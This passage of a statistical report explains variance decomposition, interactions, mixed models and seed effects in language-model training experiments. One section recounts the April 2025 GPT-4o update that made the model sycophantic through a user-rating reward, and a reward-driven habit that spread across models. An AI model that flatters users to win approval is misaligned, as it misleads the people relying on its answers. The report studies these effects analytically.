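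| | 600 million parameters | 1.43 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million tokens of text | 4.140 | 4.262 |
| 2 billion tokens of text | 2.476 | 2.361 |

The larger model was worse by 0.122 with little text and better by 0.115 with more text. These effects nearly cancel, so the main effect of size is close to zero, and a developer who looked only at main effects would conclude that size hardly matters. The interaction is also easy to overlook because it accounts for only 0.4% of the variance in these four numbers, compared with 99.6% for the amount of text, even though it determines which model to build.

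This reversal itself depends on weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. Jeha and colleagues trained all four models with a weight decay they had chosen for a much smaller model. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, an earlier paper they cite, found that much stronger weight decay makes larger models better again, even on heavily repeated text.

Without a reversal, a table with two levels of each factor can always be made additive, but sometimes only on a strange scale. The invented coding scores from the start of this report were 40 for the old model, 44 with new post-training, 50 with new data and 70 with both. Taking logarithms does not remove this interaction, because the new post-training raises the score by 10% on the old data and by 40% on the new. An additive scale would have to treat the step from 40 to 44 as equal to the step from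 50 to 70. Nobody would choose such a scale before seeing the results, and it would be unlikely to make the next experiment's results additive.

### Giving credit for an interaction

When an interaction is real and the scale is the right one, the most informative way to report it is on its own line of the table. But people often want one number per factor, and there are two common ways to produce it.

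The total Sobol index adds up a factor's main effect and every interaction that involves the factor, then divides by the total variance. In the invented experiment, the index for data, leaving out noise, is (756.25 + 272.25 + 6.25 + 2.25) / 3563.75, or 29%. This means that if the developer fixed the architecture and the post-training and let only the data vary, 29% of the original variance would remain, on average over the possible choices of architecture and post-training. Data's main effect alone accounts for 21%, and the two numbers would be equal if the effects were additive.

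Since each factor's total index includes every interaction the factor is involved in, the total indices add up to more than 100%. Shapley shares avoid this by using a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The method adds the factors in every possible order, records how much each one increases the explained variance, and averages the results. In a balanced experiment, this splits each interaction equally among the factors involved.

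| | Main effect alone | Total Sobol index | Shapley share | Main effect on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 68.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% | 78.9% |
| Data | 21.2% | 29.1% | 25.1% | 19.7% |
| Architecture | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Sum | 91.6% | 108.5% | 100% | 100% |

A total Sobol index near zero means that the factor has little effect at any tested setting of the other factors. A main effect near zero does not imply this, as the Arabic models show. Shapley shares add up to the total variance, but splitting each interaction equally among its factors is a convention, and no experiment could show that half of an interaction belongs to the data.

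The same averaging can divide the credit for the coding model's improvement from 40 to 70 between the new data and post-training. The new data added 10 points when it came first and 26 when it came second, so its Shapley value is 18, and post-training gets the other 12. These values are a fair way to divide a bonus between two teams, but they are poor forecasts, because no model in the table gains 18 points from the new data.

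A table can hold only a few values of a continuous setting such as the learning rate. Functional ANOVA extends the method by treating the response as a function of the settings and splitting that function into a constant, a curve for each setting, a surface for each pair, and so on. Each piece must average to zero over each of its settings, just as effects in a table sum to zero. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown brought this approach to machine learning in 2014. They fitted a statistical model to the results of completed runs and decomposed the fitted model, so they didn't need a full grid of runs.

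### A grid that became less additive as models grew

Jeha and colleagues had enough compute to run an ordinary grid for their Arabic and English models. They varied the number of times the Arabic text could be repeated (seven levels from 1 to 100), the weight decay (five levels) and the learning rate (five levels). Because the total number of training tokens was fixed at each model size, more repetition of Arabic meant less English. The response was the loss on held-out Arabic text, and each entry below is a percentage of its variance.

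| Term | 380 million parameters | 600 million | 1.43 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 30.2 | 41.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Learning rate | 53.8 | 26.8 | 6.3 |
| Weight decay × learning rate | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23.9 |
| Repetition × weight decay | 1.0 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Repetition × learning rate | 11.0 | 20.4 | 16.2 |
| Residual | 1.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |

Main effects account for 84% of the variance in the smallest of these models, 69% in the next and 12% in the largest. A developer could choose the learning rate first and the weight decay afterwards without losing much at 380 million parameters, but at 1.43 billion, according to Jeha and colleagues, tuning them one after the other can miss the best combination by several percent.

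For the largest model, the share of variance credited to repetition depends heavily on the measure. Repetition's main effect is 0.9% of the variance. If we count the whole residual as a three-way interaction, repetition's total Sobol index is 65% and its Shapley share is 27%.

That assumption is doubtful because each cell held a single run, so the residual also contains noise. Ordinary seed noise is probably too small to matter. In the 300-million-parameter models described earlier, loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.008, while the best and worst combinations of weight decay and learning rate differed by 0.97 in the Arabic-only runs at 1.43 billion parameters. Five of the 25 combinations matter much more. They performed so badly that Jeha and colleagues classed them as outliers, and removing them cut the residual from 39% to about 4%. With one run each, nobody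 can tell whether those settings always fail or failed by chance.

After the five failures were removed, the repetition × weight decay interaction accounted for 41% of the variance, and the weight decay × learning rate interaction accounted for 29%. The conclusion that the effects are far from additive in the largest model therefore doesn't depend on those failures.

The exact figure of 12% is less certain. A simpler analysis of the same grid, which treats weight decay and learning rate as a single factor with 25 levels, attributes 19% of the variance to repetition instead of 0.9%. In a balanced grid the two figures would have to agree, because regrouping the other factors doesn't change the averages for repetition. The mismatch suggests that some cells were empty, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the variance among the factors. The paper's methods appendix also puts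 the three-way residual below 7% at every size, which contradicts the 38.6% in its results. Even with 19% for repetition, main effects would account for about 30% of the variance at 1.43 billion parameters, far below the 84% at 380 million.

The shares also depend on which part of the grid is analysed. When Jeha and colleagues kept only the combinations of weight decay and learning rate whose average loss was within 1% of the best, repetition explained more than 95% of the variance at every model size. At 1.43 billion parameters, its share was still 87% with a limit of 12%, but fell to 52% when a limit of 14% added two more combinations. In the largest model, repetition explained 89% of the variance in a small region centred on the best settings, but only 24% in one centred on the settings that a standard rule had carried over from a 150-million-parameter model. About half of the variance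 in that second region was left in the residual.

Those carried-over settings nevertheless produced a loss within 0.6% of the best at every size. Much of the interaction in the full grid comes from combinations of extreme settings that no sensible developer would use. When interactions account for a large share of the variance, that is a reason to avoid those combinations, but the developer may not need to search the whole grid.

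Jeha and colleagues also found interactions in smaller models, with 150 million parameters. They ran a complete grid of 175 Arabic-only models, with seven amounts of distinct text in place of the repetition factor. The amount of text explained 58% of the variance, and its interaction with the learning rate explained 37.5%. This interaction came mostly from the lowest learning rate, which left models badly undertrained when there was a lot of text. After the team dropped the poor settings, the amount of text explained about 95% of the variance.

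### Improvements that do not multiply

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods in terms of compute. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. Researchers usually assume that these gains multiply, which is the additive model on a log scale. For example, if one improvement halves the compute and another cuts it to a third, the two together would cut it to a sixth.

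Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption on small models. They started with a modern Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Multiplying the separate gains from the activation function, the normalisation, the way of encoding word order and the learning-rate schedule predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times. When the team replaced all four at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network many language models used before 2017. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

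Gundlach and colleagues point out that a modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might run worse than the original Model T, because its other parts don't suit that engine. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates the importance of each part. The same thing happens with the invented coding scores. Removing the new data from the finished model lowers its score by 26 points and removing the new post-training lowers it by 20, a total of 46, although the two changes together raised the score by only 30. Adding each change separately to the old model raises its score by 10 and 4 points, a total of 14. With this kind of interaction, an ablation study will overstate the total gain if it starts from the finished model and understate it if it starts from the old one.

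The size of the shortfall depends on how the gains are calculated. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7 and 5.9 when they use individual training runs instead. Both methods give a combined gain smaller than the product of the separate gains, but for the four components the gap is modest by one method and large by the other.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, so compute interacts with architecture. In fits to models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap keeps widening. The Transformer with four older components had an exponent of −0.089, close to the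 modern version's, so the relative efficiency of the two Transformers hardly changes with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. They attribute 72% of it, on a log scale, to the change of architecture. The extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude, and a 25% change in the difference between the exponents can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

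If gains depend on compute, the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against dense Transformers. A small experiment could also lead a developer to reject a change that would help a larger model.

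### Rewards that help some base models and not others

Interactions between pretraining and post-training are harder to study because few teams can vary both, but many can apply the same post-training to several published base models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Normally, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They also tried rewarding answers at random, and rewarding only those that matched a wrong solution.

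For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 29.1 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. For Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, random and wrong rewards brought little improvement or made the models worse. Someone who tested only Qwen might therefore conclude that the reward hardly matters, although it matters a great deal for OLMo. Because the same reward helps one model and harms another, measuring accuracy on a different scale would not remove the interaction.

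Base model is a poor factor for finding causes, because Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in architecture, data and much else. Several groups have tried to work out which difference is responsible. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it does not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with any of the rewards raised the frequency of code from 65% to about 90% or more. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to a limit in the training algorithm on how far each update can change the probability of a token. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so habits that are already common can grow by more.

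Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama. It reproduced none of the problems from a test published after its release. When they trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. They also found that the official chat format sharply lowers Qwen's score before reinforcement learning, and that much of the apparent gain from that training came from the model adapting to the format and recovering the accuracy it already had without it. Part of the interaction may therefore come from how researchers measured the starting point.

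Memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards produce similar gains in some Llama models. They also calculate that the effect of the limit on updates is too weak to teach a model anything by itself. They argue that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

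Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, came closest to isolating a cause. They took two checkpoints (saved states) of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of main pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training on more specialised text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to arithmetic problems, to which the team gave random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each of the four combinations. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

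| | Earlier checkpoint trained | Later checkpoint trained |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Responses from the later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical responses and rewards, so response quality can't explain the whole difference. Architecture and size can't explain it either, because they were the same for both checkpoints. The later checkpoint's advantage is larger with its own responses than with the identical ones when measured in points (10.8 against 3.9), but smaller when measured as a ratio (4.7 against 7.5), so the direction of the interaction depends on the scale.

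The individual runs behind these averages vary widely. One run that trained the later checkpoint on the earlier one's responses rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points in its cell. The evidence for a difference between the checkpoints is stronger in the bottom row, where the largest gain is a smaller part of the total. With only one run per cell, as in most training experiments, the table could have shown almost any pattern.

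Mao and colleagues also found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems before reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%. A base model's current score is therefore a poor guide to how post-training will change the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, notes that the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates, and calls the wider dispute unsettled.

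### Sycophancy and goblins

Developers sometimes discover an apparent interaction only after releasing a model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

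That account fits both an interaction and the additive model. Suppose three changes each raised sycophancy by 3 points, too little for testers to notice. Together they would raise it by 9 points with no interaction. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without sycophancy scores for models with each change alone.

With GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions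 as other responses.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality instructions were present, but the habit of mentioning goblins spread to responses without them. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. Training and the instructions therefore had roughly additive effects on a log scale. In absolute numbers they interacted strongly, because the same proportional increase adds far more mentions where there are already many.

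OpenAI thinks a second process helped the habit spread. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the episode as the compounding effect of two post-training processes.

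If that is right, the interaction accounts for nearly all of the effect of reusing outputs, because reuse spreads goblins only if something has already put them in the outputs. But OpenAI traced one line of models, with no separate versions that had only the reward or only the reused outputs. Its evidence can show that both processes were present and could each have contributed, but not how much of the increase came from each. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Making both changes together is a sensible way to get rid of goblins, but the table's cells for the reward alone and reused outputs alone are still empty.

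## Fixed, random and mixed effects, and models that share a base model

Filling the empty cells in the goblin table would show how the reward and the reused outputs each affected one line of models, but a model trained the same way from another seed might develop the habit more strongly, or hardly at all. To find out how far a result carries over to new models, a developer needs to train with several seeds and keep track of which fine-tuned models came from the same base model.

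### Existing levels and new levels

*Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) treats an effect as fixed when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the levels in the experiment, and as random when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about new levels from the same population. A mixed model contains both kinds of effect.

In the invented experiment on harmful answers, the developer compared a dense architecture with a mixture of experts because it might build either one, so the architecture effects are fixed. The seed effects are random because the developer wants to know how much the rate could change with the next seed, rather than whether seed 7 is safer than seed 8. The useful estimate for a random effect is therefore its variance component, the variance of the effect in the population that the levels come from.

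Any training choice can be fixed or random, depending on the question.

| Factor | A question for fixed effects | A question for random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Is this mixture of experts less safe than this dense model? | How much do designs drawn at random from a search space vary? |
| Data mixture | Does this filter lower the rate of harmful answers? | How much do randomly drawn proportions of web text and code matter? |
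| Post-training recipe | Should we adopt the new recipe? | How much do results vary across the recipes that different teams use? |
| Pretraining seed | How do models built on this base model behave? | How much would repeating the pretraining change the result? |
| Fine-tuning seed | Which of these five fine-tuned models should we release? | How much would repeating the fine-tuning change the result? |

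Architecture, data and post-training are usually fixed effects, and seeds are usually random effects. But a company that plans to build all of next year's products on one finished base model can reasonably treat that model as fixed, as long as it does not apply its conclusions to the next base model.

Treating levels as random also requires that they resemble a random sample from a population. Seeds meet this condition because they are arbitrary numbers. Qwen, Llama and OLMo are not a random sample of base models, and many released models share ancestors.

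Gelman treats the whole analysis of variance as a multilevel model. Each row of the ANOVA table becomes a batch of effects with its own standard deviation, and the model estimates all the batches together. In his *Rejoinder* to critics, he calls these standard deviations more relevant than the usual sums of squares and F tests. They have a practical advantage for training experiments because they are in the same units as the response and don't exaggerate large effects by squaring them. In a *Discussion* of Gelman's paper, McCullagh (2005) doubts that ANOVA is fundamentally about multilevel models. He points out that splitting a time series into frequencies is also an analysis of variance, although it has no factors with identifiable levels.

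### Fine-tuned models nested in pretraining runs

Suppose a developer compares several data mixtures by pretraining a few base models on each and fine-tuning every base model a few times. The base models are nested in the mixtures, because each base model learned from only one mixture. The fine-tuned models are nested in the base models in the same way. For mixture *i*, base model *j* and fine-tuning *k*, the mixed model is

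yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βᵢ + pⱼ₍ᵢ₎ + εₖ₍ᵢⱼ₎

βᵢ is the fixed effect of the mixture. The random effect pⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the chance deviation due to one pretraining run and has variance σₚ². The last term is the chance deviation due to one fine-tuning run and has variance σₑ². Brackets in the subscripts indicate nesting.

Every model fine-tuned from the same base model has the same value of p, so two such models have a correlation of σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₑ²). This number, called the intraclass correlation, is also the share of the random variance that comes from pretraining.

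With *a* mixtures, *r* base models per mixture and *n* fine-tunings per base model, the mean squares have these averages over many repetitions of the experiment:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | *a* − 1 | σₑ² + *n*σₚ² + *rn* Σβᵢ² / (*a* − 1) |
| Base models within a mixture | *a*(*r* − 1) | σₑ² + *n*σₚ² |
| Fine-tunings within a base model | *ar*(*n* − 1) | σₑ² |

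If the mixtures are equally good, the first two rows have the same expected value, so the F ratio for the mixture should be its mean square divided by the mean square for base models. Dividing by the mean square for fine-tunings, as in an ordinary factorial analysis, would make F large even when the mixture had no effect. With only one base model per mixture, the middle row has no degrees of freedom, so the F ratio has no valid denominator, however many fine-tunings the developer runs.

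Subtracting the third mean square from the second and dividing by *n* gives an estimate of σₚ². Like ω², such an estimate can be negative. In Gelman's table for five treatments at eight airports, the mean square is 0.020 for treatments and 0.051 for the residual. If the treatments were random, their estimated variance component would be (0.020 − 0.051)/8, or about −0.004.

When runs crash or some base models have more fine-tunings than others, the expected mean squares become more complicated, and researchers usually use restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the variances by finding the values that make the observed results most probable, but it treats the estimated averages as the true ones, which tends to make the variances too small. REML avoids this by using only combinations of the results in which the fixed effects cancel. In a balanced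 experiment, it gives the same estimates as the mean squares, except that it gives zero where they would give a negative component.

Machine-learning researchers have used such models for several years. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposes a hierarchy of effects for the model, the optimiser, the settings, the seed and the rerun. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) fits linear mixed models to evaluation scores.

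### Ten models with one parent

Agricultural researchers have long worked with the same structure. A farmer can irrigate only a large area at a time, but can sow several varieties of wheat within it. In a split-plot design, the researcher assigns irrigation at random to large plots, divides each plot into subplots, and assigns the varieties at random to the subplots. Subplots in the same plot share soil and drainage, so ten subplots in one irrigated plot are not ten independent tests of irrigation. To judge irrigation, the researcher has to compare several irrigated plots with several dry ones. The varieties grow side by side in every plot, so differences between plots do not affect the comparison of varieties.

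Pretraining runs correspond to the large plots and fine-tuned models to the subplots. Architecture and pretraining data apply to a whole pretraining run, while the post-training recipe can differ between models with the same parent. In another *Discussion* of Gelman's paper (2005), Tjur argues that a split-plot analysis is "no more and no less than the analysis of a mixed model". He also notes that the interesting part of one example reduces to a one-way analysis of 20 machine averages. A developer with a balanced experiment can likewise average the results of the models fine-tuned from each base model, then compare those averages between data mixtures.

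To see how much the shared base model matters, suppose models trained on the same mixture have a total variance of 1, with 0.74 from pretraining and 0.26 from fine-tuning. The developer wants ten fine-tuned models for each of two mixtures.

| Models in each arm | Variance of the arm's average | Variance of the difference between arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 base model, 10 fine-tunings | 0.74/1 + 0.26/10 = 0.766 | 1.53 |
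| 5 base models, 2 fine-tunings each | 0.74/5 + 0.26/10 = 0.174 | 0.35 |
| 10 base models, 1 fine-tuning each | 0.74/10 + 0.26/10 = 0.100 | 0.20 |

Ten fine-tunings of one base model provide about as much information as 1.3 independently trained models. Increasing the number of fine-tunings per base model from ten to a thousand would lower the variance of the difference only from 1.53 to 1.48, because the two base models would still differ by chance.

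The developer cannot see this problem in the results, because ten models with one parent differ from each other only through fine-tuning. Their spread suggests a variance of 0.26, so the usual formula for two independent groups gives the difference between the mixtures a variance of 2 × 0.26/10 = 0.052. The true variance is 29 times as large. If the two mixtures were equally good, a standard t test at the 5% level would still show a significant difference about 70% of the time. Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication.

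Sharing a base model helps when comparing post-training recipes. If the developer applies each of two recipes ten times to the same base model, the random effect of pretraining is the same for both recipes and cancels out, so 0.052 is the right variance for that base model. Pairing runs by seed can help in a similar way. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the baseline's benchmark average varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain over the baseline varied by only 0.2.

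That small variance applies to only one base model, though, and a recipe may work better on some base models than on others. The mixed model then needs another random effect, for the interaction between base model and recipe. If the difference between the recipes varied across base models with a variance of 0.20, the uncertainty about the next base model would be at least that large, no matter how many times the developer fine-tuned the first one. The OLMo experiment with random rewards had 16 runs in each cell, but all of them started from checkpoints of a single pretraining run. They are good evidence of how much results vary between reinforcement learning runs on that model, but they can't show how the result would vary with another pretraining seed.

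### A lottery among 278 pretraining runs

The figure of 0.74 comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, by Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park. They pretrained 278 small Transformers, which differed only in the seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified each city by a code number and never gave its coordinates, so the models had to infer the map from the statements.

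Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between two line segments that each join a pair of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. They tested the models on combinations of cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10.

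The final pretraining losses of all 278 runs lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the combined test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 runs scored above 0.205, Yang and Park's threshold for counting a model as having generalised at all, and only 15 reached 0.30.

Pretraining loss poorly predicted which runs would succeed. It accounted for 17% of the variance in accuracy, and only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the best 15. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each had reached the same loss, accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Testing on new examples like those used in fine-tuning did not reveal the difference either, because the median run scored 0.89 on them.

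Each of the 278 runs was fine-tuned only once, so the range from 0.07 to 0.50 also includes some luck from fine-tuning. To separate the two sources, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the runs with fourteen seeds each. The first column gives the class they had assigned to each run based on its original score.

| Pretraining run | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
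| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Boundary | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Boundary | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Boundary | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Bad | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Bad | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The worst fine-tuning of a good run was far better than the best fine-tuning of a bad one. The third boundary run has a median well below the 0.205 threshold for its class, so its original score probably came from a lucky fine-tuning. The boundary runs also varied much more than the others, which violates the assumption that σₑ² is the same for every base model. A single fine-tuning variance component therefore averages over runs that differ greatly in how much fine-tuning luck affects them.

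### From F to a variance component

The pretraining seed's share of 89.9%, mentioned earlier, comes from these 98 fine-tuned models, with an F ratio of 125. Yang and Park then repeated the analysis with 43 randomly drawn pretraining runs, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, and got a share of 73.6% and an F ratio of 28.9.

Both percentages are intraclass correlations, and they follow directly from F. In this one-way design, the mean square between pretraining runs estimates σₑ² + *n*σₚ², and the mean square within them estimates σₑ². Dividing the first by the second shows that F − 1 estimates *n*σₚ²/σₑ². The share due to pretraining is therefore

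σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₑ²) ≈ (F − 1) / (F − 1 + *n*)

For the seven runs this gives 124/(124 + 14) = 0.899, and for the 43 runs it gives 27.9/(27.9 + 10) = 0.736.

The corresponding values of η² are 89.2% and 75.8%, slightly lower than the intraclass correlations. η² describes the particular models in the experiment, and it is raised by noise in each run's average. The intraclass correlation estimates a share in the population of seeds, so it removes this noise. It also corrects for having only seven runs, whose spread around their own average understates the spread in the population. This correction raises the estimate by more than removing the noise lowers it.

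The 73.6% figure, from the 43 runs, is a much better estimate for a new seed than the 89.9% from the seven runs. Yang and Park picked those seven to span the whole range, and five of them came from classes that make up only 22% of the 278. Choosing extreme levels inflates a variance component just as it inflates η². The 43 runs are a real sample of the population. Their standard deviation was 0.036 between pretraining runs and 0.021 between fine-tunings of the same run. Assuming normal distributions, the 95% confidence interval for the pretraining share is about 65% to 82%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because most runs scored near the bottom and a few scored far higher.

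A random effect can still have a cause that researchers can find. In an ANOVA table, "pretraining seed" is a label for differences between runs that nobody has measured. Yang and Park suspected that lucky runs had formed a better internal map of the cities. When they gave some models the true coordinates throughout training, accuracy on the combined test rose from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates brought no improvement. Training two bad runs to match the internal states of a super run raised their accuracy from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27, but training them to match its outputs had no such effect.

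### Neither the initial parameters nor the data order

A pretraining seed sets both the initial parameters and the data order, so varying the seed confounds their effects. Yang and Park separated these effects by taking ten seeds and pretraining a model with each seed's initial parameters and every seed's data order. This gave a 10 × 10 grid of the ten original runs and 90 new combinations.

Initial parameters from high-scoring runs did not tend to do well with other data orders, so good initial parameters alone do not explain a lucky run. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its initial parameters with the other data orders was −0.12. The corresponding correlation for data orders was 0.02. The best original run scored 0.41, but its initial parameters averaged 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initial parameters. The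 best new combination scored 0.36, although the two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

Yang and Park read the grid as evidence of an interaction, but each cell holds a single pretraining run, so the analysis cannot formally separate the interaction from noise. Random variation in fine-tuning is probably too small to explain a fall from 0.41 to 0.15, but tiny numerical differences during pretraining might also matter. Training could be so sensitive that changing either factor produces an effectively random new result. In that case, nearly all the variance would fall in the interaction, and a developer who found good initial parameters could not reuse them with new data.

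These were six-layer models trained on artificial statements about cities, and Yang and Park do not know whether the lottery persists in large-scale pretraining. They also tested the ten public pretraining runs of Pythia at each of two sizes. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately. Accuracy across runs ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. Each run was again fine-tuned only once, so these ranges do not show how much of the variance came from pretraining.

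### Seeds in larger language models

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues varied the initial parameters and the data order of a 300-million-parameter language model without crossing them. The variance of the loss, calculated by squaring their standard deviations, was 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ when only the initial parameters changed, 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ when only the data order changed, and 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ when both changed. The variance with both changed was well below the sum of the other two, 11.0 × 10⁻⁵.

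If the two sources were additive, the first two variances would sum to the joint variance. With an interaction, their sum is larger, because each contains the whole interaction and the sum counts it twice. Subtracting the joint variance from the sum leaves 4.3 for the interaction, which is 63% of the joint variance. The initial parameters alone account for 23% and the data order alone for 14%. Divided by the joint variance, the first two variances are total Sobol indices of 86% and 77%.

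That would agree well with Yang and Park's grid, but Kim and colleagues had only five runs for each arrangement. The joint standard deviation of 0.0082 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005 to 0.024, so the three variances are statistically indistinguishable and the effects could still be additive.

Benchmark scores vary more between seeds than loss does. *Physics of Language Models* reports differences between seeds of up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. On two tests that rely heavily on retrieving information from a text, the differences reached 8 and 9 points. Academic researchers often compare architectures at this scale, where a gain of 2 points may be due only to the choice of seed.

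Van der Wal and colleagues found more stable results in their 50 Pythia runs, in which the seeds changed both the initial parameters and the make-up of the batches. Average accuracy was similar across seeds at each model size, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Both of those runs had loss spikes during pretraining. Yang and Park used the same ten runs, so some of their range from 0.30 to 0.54 may come from these two runs rather than from ordinary variation between seeds.

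Models with similar average accuracy did not necessarily give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. κ settled at about 0.5. A seed can therefore contribute little variance to a benchmark average and still change many individual answers.

### When seeds outweigh the recipe

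The random seed used in fine-tuning can also have a large effect in models of practical size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model of about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added parameters. After weeks of comparing data sets and recipes, they trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek test. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured.

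The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but it comes from only three runs, so its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7. If 4.4 is right, reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two recipes would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not run that many in either case. In one of their comparisons, training on carefully selected examples produced a score of 69.5 and training on the same number of random examples produced 69.0, which is no evidence of a difference.

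Other responses hardly differed between the three models, which all reasoned in Greek almost all the time and had typical reasoning lengths between 132 and 152 words. But the low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its low score came from formatting. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also used three fine-tuning seeds, and found that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more than scores on MMLU. A variance component for seeds therefore applies only to the response it was estimated for.

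One recipe effect stood out when Kirouane and Petrocheilos pooled 15 fine-tuned models. The six trained only on examples with written reasoning averaged 73.6, while the nine with a second phase that added ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. This 6.9-point gap is large, because with a seed standard deviation of 4.4, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points by chance. A permutation test, which reshuffles the recipe labels among the models, gave a p-value of 0.0008.

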